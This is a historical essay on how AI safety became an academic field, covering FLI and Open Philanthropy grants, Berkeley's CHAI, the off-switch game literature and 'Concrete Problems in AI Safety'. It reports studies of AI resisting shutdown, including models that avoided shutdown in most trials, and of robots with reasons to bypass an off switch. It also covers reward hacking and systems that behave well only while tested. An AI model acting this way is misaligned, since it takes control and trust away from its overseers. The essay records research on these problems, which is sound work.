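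Open Philanthropy also thought it somewhat risky that FLI relied entirely on volunteers, none of them trained in public relations. A headline like *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* might have been a problem for a professor whose colleagues already thought the subject silly, but Open Philanthropy was generally satisfied with the coverage. It accepted the blame for one misunderstanding about the timing of FLI's press release. FLI's staff reviewed both of Open Philanthropy's assessments before publication, which may have softened them.

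The August 2015 assessment ends with a long list of personal ties. Daniel Dewey of FHI, who helped run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. Five applicants had connections with FHI, where Beckstead was still a research associate, and two proposals came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he was a trustee. MIRI submitted two more proposals. Its former director worked for GiveWell by then, and its director at the time, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. One applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy, and another was a long-standing donor to GiveWell.

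Nothing suggests that these ties decided an award, and Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing them. The competition had similar overlaps. Russell, who had drafted the research priorities with Tegmark and Dewey, won the largest project grant, and the director of Dewey's institute won the largest award overall. In 2015 FLI could hardly have found people who understood the subject and knew none of the applicants. But a computer scientist outside this circle had some reason to wonder whether the competition was as open as it looked.

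### Existing interest or relabelled work

When Open Philanthropy reviewed the results in April 2017, it was more concerned than before about proposals that mentioned safety but continued work the applicants would have done anyway. It declined to name any, to avoid harming reputations. It sorted many of the 37 awards into groups, but with low confidence because it had not studied them in depth.

| Awards | Open Philanthropy's impression |
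|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising, and unlikely to have happened without the competition |
| 6 | Policy and strategy; at least some might well have happened anyway |
| 8 | People or groups in effective altruism, somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
| 2 | Training in reasoning skills, including the summer school; probably valuable |

On this reading, about a third of the awards clearly helped the field. The eight awards in the fourth row are the best evidence that FLI found interest that already existed. Five awards to people at FHI, MIRI and the Centre for Effective Altruism totalled about $2.1 million, including Cambridge's share of the policy centre. Almost a third of the money therefore went to groups that had worked on the subject before Musk funded it.

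The number of applications is weaker evidence of interest in AI safety than it seems, because a first-round entry took only a few hundred words and a CV, and researchers short of funds had every reason to apply. Still, several hundred teams were willing to put their names to an application for AI safety money within weeks of being asked, which few people would have predicted a year earlier.

The publications give some support to the worry about relabelling. FLI told Open Philanthropy that the competition had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers. FLI's own list of selected publications also has 43 entries, but at least five are technical reports, working papers or preprints, including the two MIRI papers that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had found unimpressive. One of the reports dates from 2013, two years before the competition. Some of the conference papers have titles that would be unremarkable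 in any computer science department, such as *Algorithms for Differentially Private Multi-Armed Bandits*. Such titles are not evidence of the researchers' motives, and FLI had expressly invited near-term work. Still, a count of papers cannot distinguish new safety research from existing research that had gained a new sponsor.

Teaching is better evidence of change, because a professor has to choose to offer a new course. In spring 2016 Russell, Tom Griffiths and Anca Dragan taught a graduate course at Berkeley on "Human-Compatible AI", and Joshua Greene taught a Harvard seminar that covered topics from the origins of morality to superintelligent machines. Tom Dietterich had won $200,000 to study how AI systems can act safely in situations their designers never anticipated. In February 2016 he made robust AI the subject of his presidential address to AAAI, for which he could have chosen any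 topic in the field.

The competition may also have influenced public funders. An NSF programme director consulted Russell about a call for research on systems that monitor themselves, and Russell argued for language similar to FLI's. But the director had contacted him partly because of the open letter, so the letter may have had more influence than Musk's money. Open Philanthropy suspected a link between the competition and a DARPA programme on AI systems that explain their decisions, but had no specific evidence.

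A fairer test would compare the eight winners just below the original funding cutoff with the applicants who narrowly missed out even after Open Philanthropy's money arrived. The two groups had proposals of similar quality, so a difference in what they worked on five years later would mostly reflect the grants. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because FLI kept the rejected proposals confidential.

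## The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley

Stuart Russell won the largest project grant in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, but it was about $340,000, enough to fund little more than one student's doctorate. In August 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, with $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy. Philosophers directed the centres at Oxford and Cambridge, whereas Russell was a computer scientist working in one of the world's leading AI departments. CHAI's students could study AI safety while earning an ordinary doctorate in computer science, under supervisors whose recommendations other computer scientists trusted.

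### Russell's standing and the first grant

Russell wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* page, more than 1,300 universities in 118 countries use the book, so many reviewers of AI papers probably learned the subject from it. Russell had also chaired Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences. Colleagues who disagreed with him about superintelligence couldn't easily dismiss him as an outsider who didn't understand AI.

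Open Philanthropy wrote that Russell appeared more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any other comparably senior, mainstream academic it knew of. It expected a centre to help other researchers learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers in it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure the subject's place within AI and machine learning.

When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation in the field, as judged by at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, well short of Russell's plans. He thought a fully funded centre could spend up to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He had applied to the National Science Foundation for another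 $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result because the competition was stiff and the decision was months away. It knew of nobody else likely to give a substantial sum soon, so CHAI began with one dominant donor.

Seven other professors joined Russell as co-investigators or collaborators. Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley, where Abbeel and Dragan worked on robots and Griffiths was a psychologist. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern were at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja were at the University of Michigan. All seven already had faculty posts, so they would keep their jobs if the centre lost its funding, whereas almost everyone at FHI depended on a short contract.

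A list of collaborators can overstate how much they work on a subject. CHAI's description of Selman's research, for example, covers sustainability, reasoning and planning, but not safety. Much of the early work came from the Berkeley professors and their students.

CHAI also had help from outside the university. Andrew Critch, a mathematician, took leave from MIRI to help launch both CHAI and a nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. He became CHAI's first research scientist in 2018. The nonprofit employs Russell's assistant, who works at CHAI, so the centre can use staff whom the university doesn't have to hire, an option that FHI could have used during its hiring freeze.

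### A robot that lets people switch it off

When the centre opened, Russell said that his group's research had already produced "surprising new ideas" about how to design safe AI (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*). One of these ideas was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to pay attention, so the robot does more than infer the person's wishes by watching.

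In November 2016 the group applied this idea to the problem that a machine with a goal has a reason to resist being switched off. In Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined what would change if the machine was trying to help a person but wasn't sure what that person wanted.

In their game, the robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to the person. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only an estimate. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or press the switch. Suppose the robot thinks that *U* is +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Its options are worth, on average:

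- **Acting:** 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2
- **Switching itself off:** 0
- **Deferring to the person:** 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

Deferring is best because the person will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The general result is

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. The proof is short. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0, so its average is at least as large as the average of either. If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, deferring is strictly better.

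Economists and AI researchers already knew a very similar theorem, which holds that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average. In the game, the off switch supplies the information. If the person presses it, the robot learns that the action was bad.

This is the main difference from MIRI's earlier work on corrigibility, which at best made a system indifferent to its shutdown button. The robot gains from waiting only because the person's decision depends on *U*. If it treated the switch as a random event, waiting would never beat the better of its other two options. In the example above, a switch that worked by coin toss would make waiting worth −0.1, and the robot would do better to turn itself off.

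### When the robot does better not to ask

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two limits to their result. A robot that is certain of *U* learns nothing by asking, and a person who makes mistakes may stop a good action or allow a bad one. A robot that is certain of its own judgement and doubts the person's has a reason to bypass the switch. The table extends the example to more confident robots and to a person who chooses wrongly 10% of the time.

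| Robot's estimate | Act | Switch off | Ask a person who never errs | Ask a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +1, 40% chance of −2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| 99% chance of +1, 1% chance of −2 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.889 |
| Certain of +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The unsure robot should ask either person. If the person sometimes errs, the other two robots should act without asking. This can be right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But the same calculation would lead a wrongly confident robot to ignore a competent adult.

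Designers can't solve this by making every robot extremely unsure about what people want, because such a robot can't propose useful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They also assumed that the person was the only source of information about *U*. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

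The original analysis of human error assumed that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. Other researchers, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), extended it to any pattern of error and any belief the robot might have in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. In their version, the robot should act without asking when it expects human vetoes to prevent more good than harm. They represented a person who errs as someone deliberately minimising their own utility, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises as artificial.

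*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which MIRI funded, considered what can happen when the programmers make a mistake. In its example, an action is worth 2 points if the person has one kind of preference and −50 if they have another, but a sign error makes the robot score the second case as +54. When the person objects, the robot may correctly infer that they have the second preference, and its faulty formula then gives it even more reason to go ahead. Carey showed that if the error has a 10% chance of occurring, no way of instructing the robot gives the person a positive result on average.

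Forcing the robot to obey a shutdown order restored a positive result, but only if the robot could not avoid the situations in which the order worked. This objection is serious because people want an off switch mainly in case the designers have made a mistake. Carey concluded that the Berkeley theorems were "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

Russell's group also studied robots with wrong models of what people care about. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) found that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys less than it should, while one whose model includes irrelevant factors obeys more. They advised designers to include too many factors rather than too few. They didn't favor blind obedience, because a robot with a perfect model could always do better than one that followed every order.

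The philosopher Sven Neth showed how little human error it takes to undo the result. In an example that Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts from Russell, a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects her preferences, so asking gains only half a point. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth

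40.5 − 41ε,

and Rob should stop asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Alice might lie, deceive herself, or speak over a bad line.

One could reply that Rob is right to book, given what it believes. Neth answers that Rob's starting beliefs might be badly wrong. The game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to write down exactly what people want. But if Rob's obedience depends on its starting beliefs about what people want, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard.

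CHAI's own researchers later found a problem that doesn't require anybody to make a mistake. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagined an assistant that can run some code to delete a person's files. The person knows which version of the operating system is installed, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

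| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. A helpful assistant therefore has a reason to bypass the switch even if the user is perfectly rational. The problem goes away if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, but letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the assistant ask less often.

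The original theorem is correct, but each of these results narrows the conditions under which it applies. It also may not apply to the AI systems companies now build. Neth points out that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen of these models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in the third, Grok 4.

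Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. Thorstad concludes that such experiments give little reason to expect resistance when a shutdown would prevent a catastrophe. The experiments don't rule it out either, since nobody tested that situation. Thorstad also objects that the proposed technical solutions make systems perform worse, a drawback that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already found in their own.

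### Why AI conferences accepted this kind of work

The paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning appeared in 2016 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and *The Off-Switch Game* appeared at IJCAI in 2017. Their subject was close to that of MIRI's corrigibility paper, which had appeared at a workshop, but the Berkeley group described the problem in terms reviewers already used. Russell's textbook presents AI as the design of rational agents that maximise a given objective, and *The Off-Switch Game* presented uncertainty about the objective as a generalisation of this approach.

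Researchers knew that a robot could usually ignore uncertainty about its reward and use the average reward instead, because it would behave the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that this is true only if the robot can't learn more about the reward, and that an off switch gives it a way to learn. A reviewer could find that interesting without believing in superintelligence, and could check the proof in a few minutes. Economists had studied a similar problem in employment contracts, where a company can't specify in advance everything it wants an employee to do.

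The funding was also partly conventional. *The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges a National Science Foundation career award and Berkeley's research centre for automated driving, in addition to Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Its lead author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, was a doctoral student with a National Science Foundation fellowship.

The later criticism is good evidence that this approach worked academically. Researchers in Australia, Sweden and elsewhere could take the same small model, change one assumption and show exactly what followed. *Philosophical Studies* accepted Neth's paper, in which Neth thanked the audience at CHAI's seventh annual workshop for their comments. The off-switch game gave AI safety something it had lacked, a problem on which specialists could tell a good answer from a bad one, though being easy to check doesn't necessarily make it the problem that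 matters most for real systems.

### Where the students went

CHAI's people page names sixteen former members who studied for doctorates at Berkeley. It gives these as their latest jobs:

| Type of employer | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 8 | Michael Dennis, Scott Emmons and Rohin Shah (Google DeepMind); Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI); Smitha Milli (Meta); Thanard Kurutach (Cruise); Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |
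| Nonprofits | 5 | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR AI); Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety); Lawrence Chan (METR); Daniel Filan (MATS) |
| Universities | 3 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT); Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton); Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford) |

Some of these jobs may have changed, because CHAI doesn't keep the page fully up to date. In September 2026 the page still listed one professor's July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming.

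All three people with university posts began their doctorates in 2012 or 2013, before CHAI existed. None of those listed as starting in 2016 or later has become faculty, though two former postdoctoral researchers have, at Oregon State University and the University of Southern California. CHAI's doctoral students have mostly gone to companies and nonprofits, so they have supplied fewer supervisors to other universities.

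Many of the sixteen would have done well without the centre, since Berkeley attracts some of the strongest applicants. Shah's case is better evidence of CHAI's influence. He began his doctorate working on software that writes programs, became convinced that safety was important, and moved to CHAI in his fourth year. He also wrote a weekly summary of new alignment research for his colleagues, and in April 2018 he opened it to the public as the *Alignment Newsletter*. Researchers could then follow work that had been scattered across conferences, technical reports and blogs. Shah now works on safety at Google DeepMind.

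The centre also recruited people through internships, which began in 2017. Erik Jenner, Michelle Li and Johannes Treutlein interned there and later returned as doctoral students. Andrew Garber joined as an intern after finishing a bachelor's degree in statistics in 2024, and by November he was joint first author of the paper about the file-deleting assistant.

### Money and leadership since 2021

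Open Philanthropy renewed its support in January 2021 with a second five-year grant, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. The grant amount, which Open Philanthropy updated in April 2024, is $11,955,246, or about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the rate of the first grant. Open Philanthropy intended the grant to expand both research and student training.

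Open Philanthropy was by far CHAI's largest donor among the effective altruism funders. The EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy by June 2022, compared with nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. On those figures, Open Philanthropy gave about 95% of the three funders' combined total.

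Russell still directs the centre, according to a 2026 copy of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stuart Russell*. Since 2022 he has also directed Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public. Mark Nitzberg, who founded a company that made technology for people with poor sight, is CHAI's executive director. CHAI's people page lists twenty current doctoral students, the latest of whom started in autumn 2025, though some who started in 2019 or 2020 have probably finished. Newer faculty members include Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, who use AI to study health and society, so the centre's interests now extend well beyond controlling advanced systems.

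Its recent output is harder to judge because the only progress report listed in the menu of the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *News* page covers the year to May 2023. The second grant's five years, counted from the award date, ended in January 2026. That month the university advertised for an AI safety researcher at the centre, at a salary of $124,200 to $156,000. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) offered the post for one year, extendable depending on performance and funding.

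## Turning safety into publishable machine learning research

In June 2016, two months before CHAI opened at Berkeley, six researchers published a list of five safety problems that a machine learning student could start on at once. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. Four of the six were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute's competition. MIRI had announced its own machine learning agenda a month earlier but had little practical experience of the subject, whereas some of the six built machine learning systems professionally.

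### Why they wrote about "accidents"

Amodei and colleagues called their subject "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from a machine learning system because its designers chose the wrong objective, were careless about how it learned, or made some other mistake. The definition covers harm of any size, from a broken vase to a catastrophe. It excludes deliberate misuse and attacks by hackers, and the paper treats privacy and fairness as related but separate subjects.

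"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentioned superintelligence mainly to set it aside. It argued that extreme scenarios weren't needed to discuss accidents and could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". It predicted that the problems would grow as systems learned more by trial and error, worked in more complicated surroundings and acted with less supervision. Readers could accept this without any opinion on when machines would match people, and even those who shared Andrew Ng's doubts about preventing evil AI could study accidents such as a robot breaking a vase.

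### Five problems for a cleaning robot

The robot may break a vase because its objective doesn't mention vases. Suppose it earns 20 points for carrying a box across the room and loses one point per second. Going straight through the vase takes 8 seconds and scores 12, while going round it takes 10 seconds and scores 10. The designer could deduct points for broken vases, but an office contains far too many other things to list. A more general remedy for such "negative side effects" is to penalise change of any kind:

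score = task reward − λ × *d*(*s*, *s*₀).

Here *d* measures how far the room's present state *s* is from a reference state *s*₀, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If *s*₀ is the room as the robot found it, the robot loses points even when somebody else puts a cup on a desk, so it has a reason to stop them. A better reference is the room as it would have been if the robot had stood still. But stopping suddenly can cause harm when a robot is carrying a heavy box, and somebody must still decide whether a spinning fan counts as constantly changing or as unchanged.

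Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot's power to change things. An existing measure called empowerment counts, in bits, how precisely an agent can control what happens next. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes has two settings, so it provides only 1 bit, while choosing which of 1,024 pens to put on a desk provides 10 bits, although the choice hardly matters. A penalty on empowerment could even lead the robot to smash a vase to lose the option of smashing it later. They proposed starting with a simpler experiment in which a program moves a block through a room where the vases stand in different places each time, to see whether it can learn to avoid them without being told.

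"Reward hacking" means getting a high score in a way the designer never intended. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. If its designer rewards it for using bleach, because robots that clean well use more of it, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Computer programs had already done similar things. One that was supposed to evolve a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Capping the reward would remove the incentive for some extreme strategies, but a robot could still earn the maximum by closing its eyes.

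Sometimes the designer can recognise good work but doesn't have time to check it often enough. If a careful inspection of the office takes two hours and the robot needs 10,000 practice runs, inspecting them all would take about ten years of full-time work. The paper calls this problem "scalable supervision" in its summary and "scalable oversight", the term used in most later work, in its main text. One solution is to inspect a few runs carefully and let the robot learn which quicker signals predict the result, such as a person's quick answer when asked if the office is clean. Sweeping dirt under the rug would improve the quick answer but not the inspection result, so the robot should learn to avoid it, provided that the inspector looks under the rug. As a first test, the paper suggests training a program to balance a pole while showing it the reward in only 10% of its attempts.

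A robot also has to try new things in order to learn, and some of them are dangerous, like putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Many learning programs explore by acting at random. If a program acts at random 5% of the time, and one possible action in a thousand is disastrous, it will cause about five disasters in 100,000 steps. Engineers could already program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it came too close to the ground, but such rules work only for dangers the engineers have thought of. Amodei and colleagues wanted a collection of simulated worlds for research on "safe exploration" in general, with many kinds of trap, all of which a careful learner could foresee.

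The last problem, "distributional shift", arises when the robot meets conditions unlike those in its training. A robot trained in a factory might use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash the office pets with soap. The danger is greatest when the system doesn't notice that anything has changed. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of clear recordings wrong and 40% of noisy ones. If nine tenths of its training recordings are clear, its error rate looks like 8.5%. If nine tenths of the recordings it meets in use are noisy, the true rate is 36.5%. The designer can correct the estimate by giving each training recording *x* the weight

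*p**(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*),

where *p*₀ is how common such recordings were in training and *p** how common they are in use. Each noisy recording then counts nine times and each clear one a ninth of a time, which gives the right answer. But no weighting helps if the training set contained no noisy recordings. The method also assumes that a given sound still means the same thing in the new setting, which the designer can't test without new labelled examples. The paper suggested building a speech system that knows when it is likely to be wrong about noisy or accented speech.

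Researchers had already written extensively about exploration and distributional shift, and on those topics *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* largely gathered existing work under a new heading. It had less to build on for side effects and reward hacking, and it described its own ideas for those as preliminary. Its main contribution was to give all five of its problems names, a common example and experiments small enough for a student. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit it with turning Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns into a technical research agenda. They connect side effects with Bostrom's paperclip factory, and scalable oversight with the question of how people could supervise a superintelligence.

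### From workshops to the main conferences

Students also needed somewhere to publish their results. Safety research first appeared mainly at workshops, which are short meetings attached to a large conference. Workshops often accept unfinished work, so hiring committees generally give their papers less weight than those in the main programme. According to MIRI, the January 2015 meeting where its researchers presented "Corrigibility" was AAAI's first workshop on safety and ethics. Research on unfair algorithms had reached NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, slightly earlier. Hardt and Barocas's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* announced a workshop there in December 2014 on automated decisions in areas such as employment and policing.

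A year later, NIPS (now NeurIPS) gave the effects of AI on society more prominence with Osborne, Weller and Shanahan's *Algorithms Among Us*, a six-hour symposium on 10 December 2015. According to *Machine Learning Futures 1* (2016), the conference committee had revived the symposium format to keep big subjects such as deep learning from crowding out everything else, and this was one of three proposals it chose. The organisers' announcement, *Algorithms Among Us* (2015), listed privacy, military robotics, employment and liability, but not the control of advanced AI. It warned machine learning researchers to join the public debate before they became its victims, as it said genetic engineers had.

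*Machine Learning Futures 1* reports that the symposium also covered long-term fears and that the audience received it warmly. The Future of Life Institute, a co-sponsor, wrote in *The AI Wars* (2015) that many people in science and industry now agreed that safety research was needed, though it saw some "stragglers". The symposium gave researchers a place to discuss safety but did little to establish safety papers in the main programme.

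AAAI and another professional society, the Association for Computing Machinery, launched an annual conference on AI, Ethics and Society (AIES) in 2018. It is still running, and because it publishes full papers, a researcher gains more from appearing there than at a workshop. But it covers much more than safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that about 55% of AIES papers in 2025 concerned "responsible AI", which includes privacy and fairness.

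Safety workshops also continued. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* lists "Next Generation of AI Safety", a 2024 workshop at ICML, another leading machine learning conference. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now runs its own conference, and Roytburg and Miller's paper appeared in the proceedings of the second, in 2026.

These specialist meetings have not made the general machine learning conferences less important. AI safety has no authoritative journal, according to *How we define AI safety tools* by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research. The most valuable place for a young machine learning researcher to publish is still the main programme of one of the three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which accept between 20% and 30% of submissions.

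### How much safety research there is

The share of safety papers at those three conferences is therefore a good measure of how normal the subject has become. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis, covered all 55,794 papers the conferences had accepted since 2019. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

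| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 9 | 26 | 31 | 48 | 101 | 370 | 744 | 999 |
| Share of all papers | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 8.3% |

The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. Three years after *Concrete Problems*, the three conferences together accepted only nine papers that the model classified as safety research. Most of the growth came after 2023, when researchers everywhere had language models to test. *Concrete Problems* helped make safety research publishable, but it didn't by itself lead many people to publish it.

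The early figures probably understate its influence. The analysis reserved "safety" for advanced systems and misalignment, so it may well have classed work on distributional shift as reliability. Only one of the five problems from 2016, scalable oversight, has its own category among the analysis's 17 types of safety research. The model used to classify papers read only titles and abstracts, so it may also have counted some recent papers because they described familiar work in the language of safety, which had become more fashionable. Neither effect is likely to explain a 25-fold rise in the share.

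Other counts use different definitions and give quite different pictures.

| Source | Papers covered | How it classified them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Six AI conferences, 2019–2025 | Keywords for responsible AI | About 8% at each general conference in 2025; flat since 2019 |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers at 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Keywords, then a language model | 2.8% safety only, 2.9% ethics only, 0.6% both |
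| ETO | AI articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | A program trained on experts' labels | About 45,000 safety articles, or 2% |

Stanford HAI's flat trend is compatible with the steep rise in the conference analysis because HAI's category includes fairness, privacy and explanation, which many people were already working on in 2019. Security and safety together were the largest part of that category in 2025, with 641 papers, up 23% in a year.

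The most frequently quoted figure, 2%, comes from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. It is much lower than 8.3% mostly because the two figures cover different periods. From 2019 to 2023, safety made up just under 1% of papers at the three leading conferences, less than ETO found in AI research generally. ETO's definition is also far broader, because it includes work on biased data and explainable systems. It ordinarily excludes research agendas, so it would probably not count *Concrete Problems*. As Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* pointed out, ETO's method also misses safety work that companies don't publish.

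ETO has since extended its data to 2024. Its Research Almanac lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000 since 2019. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts AI research in medicine at nearly 200,000 articles, or roughly a tenth of all AI research. These figures suggest that safety's share has risen to nearly 3%, though the 21% and the tenth are both rounded.

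### Whether the hardest questions were lost

One objection to *Concrete Problems* is that it made safety research respectable by leaving out the most worrying risks. The cleaning robot closes its eyes because that raises its score, and it doesn't know it is being tested. A more capable system might recognise a test and behave well only until it was over. Good results in a toy office would be weak evidence of how such a system would behave elsewhere. Amodei and colleagues recognised this difficulty. They suggested "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would reveal a system trying to cheat, but admitted that a sufficiently capable system might recognise them.

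The conference analysis partly supports this objection. Of its 2,328 safety papers, 657 were about explaining what happens inside AI systems and 457 were about training them to behave as people want. Only 34 were mainly about scheming and deception, 27 about the theory of agents that MIRI had worked on, and 9 about keeping control of a system that might be working against its owners. *A genealogy of AI safety*, one writer's table of 323 events in the field's history, shows a similar shift away from foundations and strategy, which fell from 67% of the events in 2005 to 2013 to 6% of those in 2024 to 2026. The writer chose which events to include, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

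Familiar methods can also make a result look like progress on safety when it isn't. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) showed that more accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at detecting unusual inputs, a common test of safety. A team could therefore raise its safety score just by building a more capable classifier. The paper recommended that researchers also measure general ability and show that safety had improved by more than greater ability would explain. Some critics use the term "safetywashing" for treating such tests as proof that a system is aligned with human values.

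Hendrycks and Mazeika nevertheless wanted more benchmarks. They argued that a good benchmark makes a vague goal definite and draws in many researchers, who come to see safety as a normal concern. Supporters of the 2016 approach can point to reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Concrete Problems* had suggested training a program to predict people's judgements from a few examples, so that it could learn without constant supervision. Christiano and others developed this idea into a practical method, and *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. But the method also made language models much more useful, and Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that training on users' preferences can amount to making systems more capable, because users prefer smarter ones.

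Most of the researchers who joined the field came from outside the original safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers in 2026 whose full text was available. Doctoral students new to the field have good reason to choose problems with an established test, and most appear to do so, judging by the conference figures.

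The harder questions remained. In 2016 nobody had a system that could recognise a test, so nobody could have run an experiment on deliberate deception. Conference papers on scheming appeared once there were language models to study. Much of the other work on such questions comes out as workshop papers, reports and blog posts, which the analysis didn't count. This supports the reply that familiar problems gave researchers methods they could later apply to harder ones, though the support would be stronger if large numbers of newcomers had moved on to those harder problems.

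The 2016 paper's narrow definition of its subject may also have discouraged collaboration between safety and ethics researchers, who often study closely related questions, such as how to explain a system's decisions and how people can supervise it reliably. Roytburg and Miller found that about 83% of collaborations were between researchers from the same group. They don't trace the split to *Concrete Problems*, and fairness researchers already had their own workshop about eighteen months before the paper appeared.

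## Open Philanthropy's long-term funding of university research

By 2017 a machine learning student could find a safety problem to work on and a conference that might accept the result, but still needed funding for four or five years of research and a supervisor willing to spend time on it. Open Philanthropy set out to provide both. It had already helped fund the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition and become the main donor to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. In 2017 it began funding professors in other leading groups, and a year later it began funding students. Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is still by far the largest donor to AI safety.

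### Lessons from other young fields

Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI before he joined Open Philanthropy, studied how donors had helped earlier fields grow. Open Philanthropy published his findings in April 2017 as *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*. He chose cases partly because they resembled AI safety in mid-2016 and partly because good histories of them existed.

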